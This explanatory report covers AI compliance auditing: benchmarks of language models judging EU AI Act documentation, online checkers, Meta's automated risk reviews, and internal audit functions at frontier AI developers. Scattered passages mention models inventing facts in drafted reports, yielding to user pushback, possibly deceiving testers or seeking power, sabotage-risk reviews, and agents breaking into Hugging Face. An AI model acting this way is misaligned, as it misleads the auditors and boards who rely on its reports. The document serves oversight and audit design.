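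Software could plausibly save this much time on collecting evidence. The perfect match is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy don't say whether they wrote the tests before they knew what the experts had found, how many false alarms came up, or whether the 18 hours include setting up the system. Two systems is also a very small sample. Two of the three findings they call "penalty-triggering" concern high-risk duties that the EU had postponed by the end of July.

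The evidence for the OSCAL toolkit is thinner, since its two demonstrations involved no comparison with auditors. The paper discloses that Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the toolkit. The toolkit is free and open source, but its developer still gains if companies adopt the format. The paper also cites a 40–70% reduction in compliance costs, but that figure is for regulatory technology in general and doesn't show what OSCAL would save an AI team.

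### What a passing result leaves out

The clearest gain is that the evidence is current and anyone can repeat the test. The bank could run its controls on every new version of the loan model, and the auditor could rerun one herself instead of relying on an engineer's memory. If a manager loosens a threshold, the history of the policy file shows the old number and the date of the change. The problems with the German example could be found only because Cilla Ugarte and colleagues published their group rates, not just a statement that the model had passed a gender bias test, and because the toolkit's documentation showed how it mapped the columns.

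Compliance rules written as code mostly leave out organisational duties. Neither the OSCAL toolkit nor Governance-as-Code covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so a company could pass every test even if nobody had the authority to act on a failure. Governance-as-Code also assumes that somebody has already decided correctly whether the system is high-risk.

Paul and Nandy name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk of their approach, because a pass covers only the tests someone wrote. Teams may also start working towards the threshold. Venturalitica rightly warns engineers against lowering the age limit to 0.3 just to pass, although a result of 0.286 would fail that limit too.

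A model that meets the limits but is useless is harder to guard against. In the German data, 70% of the loans are good, so a model that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time on the full dataset. It would also approve men and women at the same rate, and would therefore pass both controls on the finished model. On UCI's page for the dataset, approving a bad borrower is counted as five times as costly as refusing a good one. By that measure, approving all 1,000 people would cost 1,500 units, while refusing them all would cost 700.

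Nobody would deploy such a model on purpose, but a team under pressure could move partway towards one by adjusting its model until the tests pass. An auditor can make this less likely by adding measures that trade off against each other, such as the cost of bad loans alongside the approval gap. She can also withhold one test from the team and run it only on the version they want to release.

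## Using language models to write and judge compliance reports

The bank's auditor can use a fixed test to compare a fairness figure with a threshold, but judging whether three pages on human oversight satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act requires reading them. Language models can read and write such documents, but they can invent facts about the system when drafting a report, or accept someone else's false statements when judging one.

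### Drafting the documents

Companies want help with compliance assessment because it is slow and expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one AI system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500.

The researchers wanted to test how well language models judge technical documentation, but companies publish almost none of it, so they had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent some. The model first described fictional high-risk systems. For each system and article of the Act, it then planned whether and how the system would break the rules, and wrote an excerpt from the technical file to match the plan.

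Legal experts rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large company in Europe might give its internal audit team. The median rating was 4 out of 5. The researchers had worked on the prompts with some of these experts because short prompts had produced violations too obvious to be realistic.

This ability is useful for writing first drafts, but it is a problem for auditors, because none of the systems described existed. A coherent technical file used to be some evidence that its authors knew the system. It is now much weaker evidence, since a cheap model can write a convincing file for a made-up system.

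Drafting with language models is safer when people supply the facts. Marino and colleagues describe a 2025 tool by Sovrano and colleagues that helps make human-drafted documentation comply with Article 11. They also mention studies from Nokia Bell Labs in which models helped practitioners fill in impact assessments.

The imaginary bank could reasonably let a language model arrange its test results under the headings of Annex IV. But if the team didn't log why it rejected a fairer version of the loan model, the language model may invent a plausible reason that nobody at the bank had. The bank can guard against this by requiring the language model to cite a record for every factual sentence and to write "missing" where it finds none. An engineer then has to fill each gap from memory and add their name and the date.

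The bank should also measure the errors that remain. Suppose a draft contains 200 factual statements. An engineer checks a random 60 against the logs and finds three false. At that rate, the whole draft contains about ten false statements. She won't find omissions this way, so someone who worked on the project also has to read the draft and look for what it leaves out.

### How AIReg-Bench tests a model's judgement

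The benchmark has 120 excerpts covering eight uses, including hiring, exam proctoring, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each concerns one of five articles: risk management, data, logs, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, marked the excerpts. Each excerpt went to three of them, who scored how likely the system was to comply with the article, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions. The experts could look things up, but the models had only the excerpt, the system description and the article.

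The main measure is weighted kappa, which compares a model's scores with the experts' median and allows for agreement by luck:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the scores) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared gap expected after shuffling the model's scores randomly among the excerpts. If the average squared gap is 0.6 before shuffling and 4 afterwards, kappa is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 4, or 0.85. Perfect agreement gives 1, and scores no better than shuffled ones give about 0. Scoring an excerpt 5 when the experts say 1 counts 16 times as much as missing by one point, because the formula squares the gaps.

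| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error, in points | Bias (positive means more lenient than the experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | −0.108 |
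| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.192 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | +0.258 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is much better than answering 3 every time, which by our calculation would come within one point of only 54% of the experts' individual scores, because the experts used the ends of the scale so often. But a one-point difference can still matter. If the bank sends everything below 4 to a lawyer, the lawyer won't see an unclear case that the experts scored 3 and the model scored 4.

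For an auditor, the last column matters as much as the first. o3 mini scored higher than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%, so it would pass many documents that a lawyer would question. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its bias shrank, but it did worse on the other three measures, including how well it ranked the excerpts.

### What the experts disagreed about

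The experts agreed only moderately with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters from about 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one, and excluding them would raise alpha to 0.786. The researchers were right to keep both experts' scores, since a company that hires one lawyer might well get someone equally strict or lenient.

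Gemini's 0.863 measures its agreement with the median of three experts, while the experts' 0.651 measures their agreement with one another. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than an expert. Taking the median cancels out much of each person's strictness or leniency, which makes it easier to agree with than a single expert. A fairer comparison would compare each expert with the median of the other experts.

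The median can also hide a serious objection. One excerpt about risk management in a credit-scoring system got scores of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark used the median, 5, as the correct score, so a model that agreed with the first expert and gave it a 1 was off by four points. An auditor would want to know why that expert scored it so low.

### A false document can get a good score

AIReg-Bench measures how well a model reads a document, but it can't check whether the document is true because the system described doesn't exist. Nothing in the photo booth's datasheet would show a model that the skin-tone figures were swapped. The model might even rate the coverage of darker-skinned faces highly.

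The benchmark's breaches also appear in the text, because the drafting model was instructed to put them there. A real company that skipped its security tests is unlikely to say so in a file meant to show compliance. Marino and colleagues interviewed professionals who described real assessments as a long dialogue between lawyers, engineers and regulators, and someone in that dialogue might ask to see the test results.

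Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documentation to get a better score. This takes very little effort when one language model writes the documentation and another judges it. A team can keep rewording and resubmitting a section until it passes, without ever changing the system. The auditor should therefore keep every submitted version. If a section's score rose from 2 to 4, she can ask which change to the system explains the difference.

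### Newer results

The AIReg-Bench models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would probably score higher. The 2026 studies test neighbouring skills.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested an automated judge that decides whether chatbots' answers comply with Chinese rules. The judge matched the majority verdict of three legal experts on 98.8% of 249 questions, with an unweighted kappa of 0.927. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.610 on a similar scale.

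The sample contained few violations, though. By our calculation, the published figures are consistent with a judge that caught 21 of 22 non-compliant answers and wrongly flagged two compliant ones. A judge that approved everything would have been right 91% of the time and had a kappa of 0. The result is impressive, but the judge's ability to catch violations, which matters most to an auditor, was tested on only 22 cases, and the experts probably disagreed about some of those.

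*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested ordinary language models and five specialised assistants on their knowledge of the AI Act, using 110 open questions. For each question, a specialist wrote up to five criteria that a correct answer had to meet. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with a basic search tool that fetched five passages of text, met every criterion on 89.4% of the questions. Only two of the specialised assistants beat the ordinary models overall, mainly because their answers were briefer and cited the law more precisely. Those two met every criterion on 89.1% and 90.3% of the questions, much the same as gpt-5.5, while the weakest assistant did so on 62.7%.

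In a second round, a scripted user replied to each of the assistant's answers by saying it might contain errors. Any auditor who reports an unwelcome finding can expect similar pressure. gpt-5.5's score barely changed with the search tool, at 89.1%, but fell from 89.1% to 84.8% with ordinary web search.

Some of the failures are debatable. Nearly every assistant failed a question about whether an AI system that sorts or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The answer key has a clear no, but the assistants said "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may reflect the question writer's preference. The assistants arguably had the better answer, because such a system would still be high-risk if it profiled people. Other mistakes were clearer. In a case about a contractor that runs a gas supply and puts its own brand on a vendor's system, most answers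 omitted the contractor's duties as a deployer.

The answer key also describes the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the deadlines, so an assistant that scores well could still give the bank an outdated one.

Other countries may have no accepted benchmark for evaluating agents that assess legal compliance. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) raises this problem for an agent that scores compliance with 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international instruments and refers some cases to people.

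### Compliance checkers on the web

Small companies often start with a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of these and studied 12 closely. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chat assistants and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. Only the chat assistants use AI, and one of them mostly follows a script.

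The researchers wrote six test cases, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a company that uses a spam filter, which carries minimal risk
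- a model built only for research, which is outside the Act

Tao and colleagues ran all six checkers through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The average length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The researchers accept that some hedging is proper in legal advice, but the reports often did not name the missing fact that would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a reader could carry out. Most of those stated a duty without explaining how to meet it.

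Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses. Only four or five covered each of the core requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of them. A company could therefore learn that its system is high-risk but find out almost nothing about the requirements for logs or data.

None of the 12 checked whether the user's answers made sense. One questionnaire treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban applies to its use by law enforcement in public places. A company with a lawful system would have to give a false answer to continue.

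The free-form chat assistant also gave inconsistent verdicts. Running on GPT-4o, it called one system prohibited, but running on GPT-5, it correctly called the same system high-risk. In another conversation, it changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but the assistant might also have given in to a user who was wrong.

The study measures coverage and wording, not how often the checkers are legally correct. Tao and colleagues recommend using the checkers for initial orientation and never as evidence of compliance. That advice matters because the most popular checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

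### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to automate this work on a much larger scale. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR in May 2025 that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to assess almost every new product or feature for possible harm to privacy, minors or public debate, and approve it before launch.

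Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify that it had met the requirements. Human review would no longer be the default. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking.

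Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). He described a system that applies rules people have already written, such as rules on deleting data, and passes anything the rules don't cover to a person.

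If Sherman's description is accurate, much of the system is closer to compliance-as-code than to a language model's judgement. An auditor can read a written rule and test it, but has to sample a model's decisions to learn how it behaves. Both rules and models rely on a form that the product team fills in. If the team doesn't realise its feature collects children's locations, it will answer on the form that it doesn't, and the rule or model will work from that wrong answer.

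In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no number. Both draw on a Business Insider report about a memo from Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti wrote that a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate results, so the company needed fewer roles in some areas. Radical Compliance notes that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in earlier years. The cuts therefore don't prove that language models had replaced the reviewers.

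By March 2026, Meta was describing AI as the core of the programme. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI fills in documents in advance, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals for problems. In most cases, he wrote, AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Its undated *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed a month.

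Protti says the results are faster and more accurate, but he doesn't give an error rate or say how often the experts overrule the first pass. An internal auditor at Meta could get those numbers. If experts overruled 4% of first passes in January and 0.1% in June, the software may have improved, or the experts may have stopped reading. The auditor could find out which by adding a few forms with deliberate mistakes to the queue.

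### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies pass security and privacy audits. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, and in January 2026 it said it had over 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

In March 2026, an anonymous critic writing as DeepDelver accused Delve of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver said that a few hundred clients had received messages in December saying that their audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet. Security staff at several of them then started to investigate. DeepDelver alleged that Delve relied on "certification mills" that approved reports without properly verifying them. TechCrunch's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* describes further accusations that Delve told customers they complied with regulations while it skipped key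 requirements and generated reports automatically.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* includes the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. The source is openly hostile to Delve, so the figure warrants caution.

Delve's founder published a long denial of the accusations and promised changes, and the accuser then came forward with more alleged details, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’*. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. WeMoral also reports a class action. Neither the lawsuit nor the break with Y Combinator establishes that the allegations are true.

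Audit reports can be similar without being fraudulent, because they contain a lot of standard text and two companies that use the same cloud service may well have the same controls. The similarity becomes damning if it extends to the findings, since conclusions that never vary can't depend on what anyone found at each client.

A customer can test whether a supplier checks its reports' conclusions against the evidence, without access to the supplier's software. The customer gives the supplier a file that lacks the evidence for one required control, such as the record of who approved access to customer data. If the report still concludes that the control works, the supplier has not checked that conclusion against the evidence. The test works equally well whether a language model, a template or a human auditor produced the report.

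### What to hand over

The evidence supports giving language models a good deal of the reading and writing, provided that a person checks something specific at each step.

| Task | Evidence so far | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange existing records in a required format | Meta does this at scale but gives no error rate | Each fact against its record, and what the draft omits |
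| Find the articles that apply | The best assistants answered about nine in ten questions fully | The current text and dates, and the company's role under the Act |
| Test a document against narrow written criteria | A reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts of the model that marked the AI Act questions | Whether the criteria are the right ones |
| Judge whether a section complies | The best 2025 model came close to the experts' median | Borderline scores, and any reason a dissenting expert gives |
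| Establish that the document is true | None of these tests measured it | Logs, data, the system itself and the people who built it |

The third row suggests how to improve the fourth. Virgolin and colleagues found in early trials that their marking model agreed more closely with the question writers when it had explicit criteria than when it compared an answer with a reference answer. So the bank's auditor would do better to ask a model "Does the file name the person who can stop the system?" than "Does the file comply with Article 14?" She has to write the smaller questions herself, and if they are poor, the model will give confident but useless answers.

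The bank should use different models to draft and judge reports, because research cited by Virgolin and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to favour their own output and longer answers. It should also log the model version and prompt behind each verdict. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a verdict changed because the document changed or because the model did, as when the chat assistant switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

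An auditor should also review a sample of the documents that a model doesn't flag, because the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed breaches. Suppose the model reads 400 sections and flags 60. The auditor reads those and a random 100 of the 340 it passed, without seeing its scores first. If she finds no breach among the 100, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the passed sections contain one she would have recognised, though that could still mean about ten sections.

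## Who does the internal audit and whom they report to

An auditor who finds a breach in such a sample has to tell someone with the power to act on it. If the bank's auditor works for the head of lending, he can ignore her report. Large companies usually avoid this with an internal audit function, a permanent team whose head reports to the board of directors.

### The internal audit function

Schuett (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit" in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Loosely, it means any audit by people inside the company, such as the SMACTR audit of the photo booth. In corporate governance, it means a particular team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks. Such a team might ask why Company X audits its photo booths but not its child-abuse tool.

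The head of the team, usually called the chief audit executive, identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of audits for roughly the next 12 months. The board approves the plan. According to Gomez and colleagues, professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Under this arrangement, business units don't decide which of their projects the auditors see, whereas at AstraZeneca they partly did.

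The standards also give auditors unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. If a company withholds too much evidence, the auditors can offer only "limited assurance", which is weaker than the usual "reasonable assurance", and they should explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

The internal audit team reports to the board, normally through its audit committee, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett notes that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how reliable that assessment is. At the imaginary bank, the risk officer might report a gap of 1.4 points between neighbourhoods. The chief audit executive might add that the test data left out two closed branches, so the real gap could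 be larger.

### The three lines

Most listed companies divide this work according to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the teams that build and run the products, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is the risk, compliance and security staff, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and has no part in running the business. Outside auditors and regulators provide additional checks.

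A frontier AI developer's safety team spans the first and second lines. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are in the first line because they are building part of the product. Colleagues who set the danger thresholds and question the product team's test results are in the second. The same person may do both jobs in one week, and would then be partly challenging her own work.

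Neither job belongs in the third line, however critical the team is. Schuett mentions Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which has an explicit mandate to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. An internal auditor would find that work valuable, but to count as internal audit, a team would also have to report to the board and examine whether management acted on its findings.

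If a safety team, a compliance department, outside testers and internal auditors all report to the board using their own terms and thresholds, directors may tire of the reports or fail to notice that nobody covered a particular risk. Schuett therefore wants the groups to share terms and, where appropriate, submit a joint report. The profession's standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate the groups.

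### Schuett's case

Schuett argues that the risks of frontier AI are unusually hard to assess because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, there is little historical data, and assessment methods are new. Some of a developer's methods are therefore probably flawed, and someone should be responsible for finding out which.

He gives four reasons why a developer's own evaluations might mislead it:

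- It may not test for a particular ability at all.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use.
- The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model, and they have reasons to want it released.
- Most tests examine only behaviour, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

An internal auditor could ask how the company chose its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. She could do the same for the company's safety framework. When Schuett was writing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate. He expected the people involved to have strong incentives to judge the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be so expensive.

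His second argument is that boards need better information. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. Altman returned and some of the directors had to resign, which suggests that the board's problem was partly a lack of power, and an auditor can't fix that by sending it better reports.

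Finally, internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who don't report to the research lead and could take the matter to the board. Because they work for the company, she would not have to leak dangerous details to an outsider. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

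Schuett concedes three limitations, the first of which is that audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that rushing is costly too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is rather weak, because an internal audit of risk management would not normally include checking the answers in a product demo.

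Senior managers can also gain informal control of internal audit, even if it officially reports directly to the board. For instance, they might influence the chief audit executive's career. To counter this, Schuett proposes having outside auditors as well.

The last limitation is that the quality of an audit depends on the auditors, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. Companies could teach auditors about AI or teach AI governance experts to audit, and he recommends some of each. Even skilled auditors would have no established method for auditing frontier AI, and they would probably face pressure to finish before the next launch.

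Schuett concludes that these limitations don't outweigh the benefits. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though companies with good controls may be more willing to pay for good auditors. There was no AI developer to study, because in 2024 none of the leading ones seemed to have an internal audit function. He still makes a persuasive case for the modest claim that a company that may be misjudging catastrophic risks should pay somebody to look for its mistakes, and a small audit team costs very little compared with training a model.

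He expects that governments will eventually need to regulate frontier AI, and suggests that the rules may require companies to have an internal audit function, as in banking. He doesn't want to rely on companies setting one up voluntarily.

### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues assume an organization has decided to have an internal audit function, and ask what it should examine, who should staff it, how often it should audit and what it should be allowed to see.

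| Choice | Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model: its abilities and safeguards | Examines the danger directly | Costs most, delays releases, dates fastest |
| | System: access, logs, monitoring, incident response | Tests controls in real use | Doesn't measure how dangerous the model is |
| | Governance: who decides, and on what information | Cheap, and findings last longest | Can look sound while technical controls fail |
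| Sourcing | In-house | Auditors know the company, and secrets stay inside | Outsiders may not believe the results |
| | Mixed | Adds outside specialists to inside knowledge | Hard to coordinate |
| | Outsourced | Quick to set up, looks independent | Secrets leave the company, and the provider may also sell it consulting |
| Frequency | Yearly | Sustainable for everyone | Findings may be stale within months |
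| | Two to four times a year | More current | Takes a lot of the audited teams' time |
| | On demand | Answers a surprise within six to eight weeks | Gives only limited assurance |
| | Continuous, by software | Finds problems almost at once | Expensive to build, and the software needs auditing too |
| Access | Structural: organisation charts, minutes, policies | Little security risk | Shows only what the company intends |
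| | Procedural: procedures, system documents | Shows whether controls are well designed | Could help an attacker get round them |
| | Operational: interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Shows what people actually do | Exposes weaknesses and private communications |
| | Technical: weights, logs, test results | Allows direct checks of models and systems | A leak could be catastrophic |

The trade-offs in the table come from reasoning and from practice in other industries. Nobody has tested the options against one another in AI companies, so the table is more useful for seeing what a company has given up than for ranking the options.

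Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits cheap and durable but insufficient on their own. They cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but didn't patch known vulnerabilities, which hackers then exploited. An AI developer could likewise get every signature its rules require for a release even though its tests miss the main danger.

They favour mixed sourcing, in which a chief audit executive inside the company can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone. Their ratings slightly overstate the case for this option. They give it the best or joint-best score on independence, expertise and cost, and a middling score on information security, but they don't score coordination, which they name as its main drawback. A company can also change its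 sourcing later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house one by 2024.

The company has to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each area. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still directed the operations. By November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. An audit plan approved in September and left unchanged for a year would have ranked cyber misuse too low. Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years.

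Late audits are a problem well beyond frontier developers. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations using AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Internal auditors are often the ones who find errors in AI output, after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could do the kind of harm that the audit is meant to prevent. But auditors rarely need a copy. They can read sensitive records in a sealed room or in a monitored, time-limited session. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, got temporary, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models, for example. If even restricted access is too risky, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance.

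### One audit from rule to board

Suppose a developer has this rule: "No new model version may serve anyone outside the research team until the head of safety and the chief executive have both signed a risk assessment of that version." The board has approved an audit of whether the company follows it. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first gets the text of the rule that was in force during the year and the minutes showing who had authority to sign. She then needs a complete list of launches. The product team offers one, but she takes hers from the deployment system and compares it with the computing bills, which show every version that served requests. She counts 64 launches, but the approval register contains 61 risk assessments.

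Two of the three launches without an assessment turn out to be harmless, because engineers were restoring an earlier, approved version after a fault. The third was a retrained model that a product director launched on a Friday while the head of safety was on leave. He says she agreed by phone. She remembers the call but thought they were discussing a test.

For the other 61, a script checks that both people signed before launch and that the hash in the assessment matches the model that went into service. All 61 pass. An auditor in a hurry might stop here and report that the company followed its rule in 61 of 62 cases.

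She also wants to know what the two signatories knew when they signed, which a script can't check. She picks the approvals for the six riskiest launches and nine others at random, reads the files and interviews the signatories separately. In two of the 15, they had signed before the final biology results came in. She then compares the dates in the full set and finds seven such cases.

The audit has therefore produced two findings of different kinds. The Friday launch broke the rule. The seven early signatures did not, because the rule never required the tests to be complete, so here the rule itself is at fault. Her report might read:

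One of 62 launches that needed approval went ahead without it, and the model served users for four days. The rule does not name a deputy for an absent signatory. The signatories approved seven other launches before they had the final test results, which the rule permits.

The auditor sends the draft to the product director and the head of safety so they can correct factual errors. They reply with what they will do, who will do it and by when. They might name a deputy in writing, require final results before anyone signs, and have the deployment software refuse any version without a matching approval.

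The chief audit executive then takes the report and the replies to the board's audit committee, and discusses them without other executives in the room. The chief executive gets a copy but can't edit the report, which matters especially here because he signed the seven early approvals. If the unapproved model had still been running when the auditor found it, the chief audit executive should have called the committee's chair that day instead of waiting for the next meeting.

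The company's lawyers will probably ask to see the draft too, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined in California. Their changes may well improve the draft. But the committee should learn of any change they requested to a finding, because rewording can easily weaken it, for example by replacing "went ahead without approval" with "was subject to a documentation gap".

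Three months later, the auditor tries to deploy a harmless test model that nobody has approved. If the software lets it through, the finding stays open.

### What AI companies have now

The leading developers have parts of this structure, mostly in the second line. Schuett's survey of public information in 2024 found no sign of a chief risk officer or a board risk committee at any of them, though he acknowledged that some arrangements might be private or have other names.

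At Anthropic, the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the safety policy, and the Trust can also elect some of the directors. The October 2024 version of the policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer could go to the board. The route to the board is necessary because the officer both approves the company's decisions and hears complaints about them. An internal audit function would not approve those decisions or run the policy.

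Anthropic has also tried something close to an internal audit of a single document. In 2025, its internal stress-testing team reviewed a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR, an independent evaluator, also reviewed the report, relying mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist, and noted where the evidence was strong or limited.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders review test results and make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review decisions, and the board could reverse them. Staff could report breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns.

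A reporting channel is of little use if nobody acts on the reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing. Schuett would want staff in such a case to be able to report directly to the board, bypassing the executives, though nobody can know whether OpenAI's board would have stepped in.

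Google DeepMind divides the work among several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approved the response when a model reached a warning threshold. That council also periodically reviewed how the company was carrying out the framework. Its parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit department and a board committee that oversees it, as large listed companies generally do. Alphabet therefore formally has a third line already, and the board could extend the internal audit plan to the safety framework without creating a new department. The same is true of Meta, where the product risk reviews described by Protti are second-line work.

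### The White House accord

In late September 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but the White House's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

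The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
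| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Written minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary. The last is also weaker than the others, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" hold the committee meeting. Stan notes that the external auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a fair question, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably benefit from stricter requirements for assessors.

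The accord strengthens the second of the three lines and adds an outside check, but it doesn't clearly create a third line. A team that monitors models every day is running a control, and someone else should check how well it does this. According to Duball, the board committee is to review internal progress reports on the company's controls. If the managers in charge of those controls write the reports, the directors will have the problem Schuett described, because they will depend on executives to learn how the executives are doing. A company could solve this within the accord by having a chief audit executive, separate from the monitoring team, report to the new committee.

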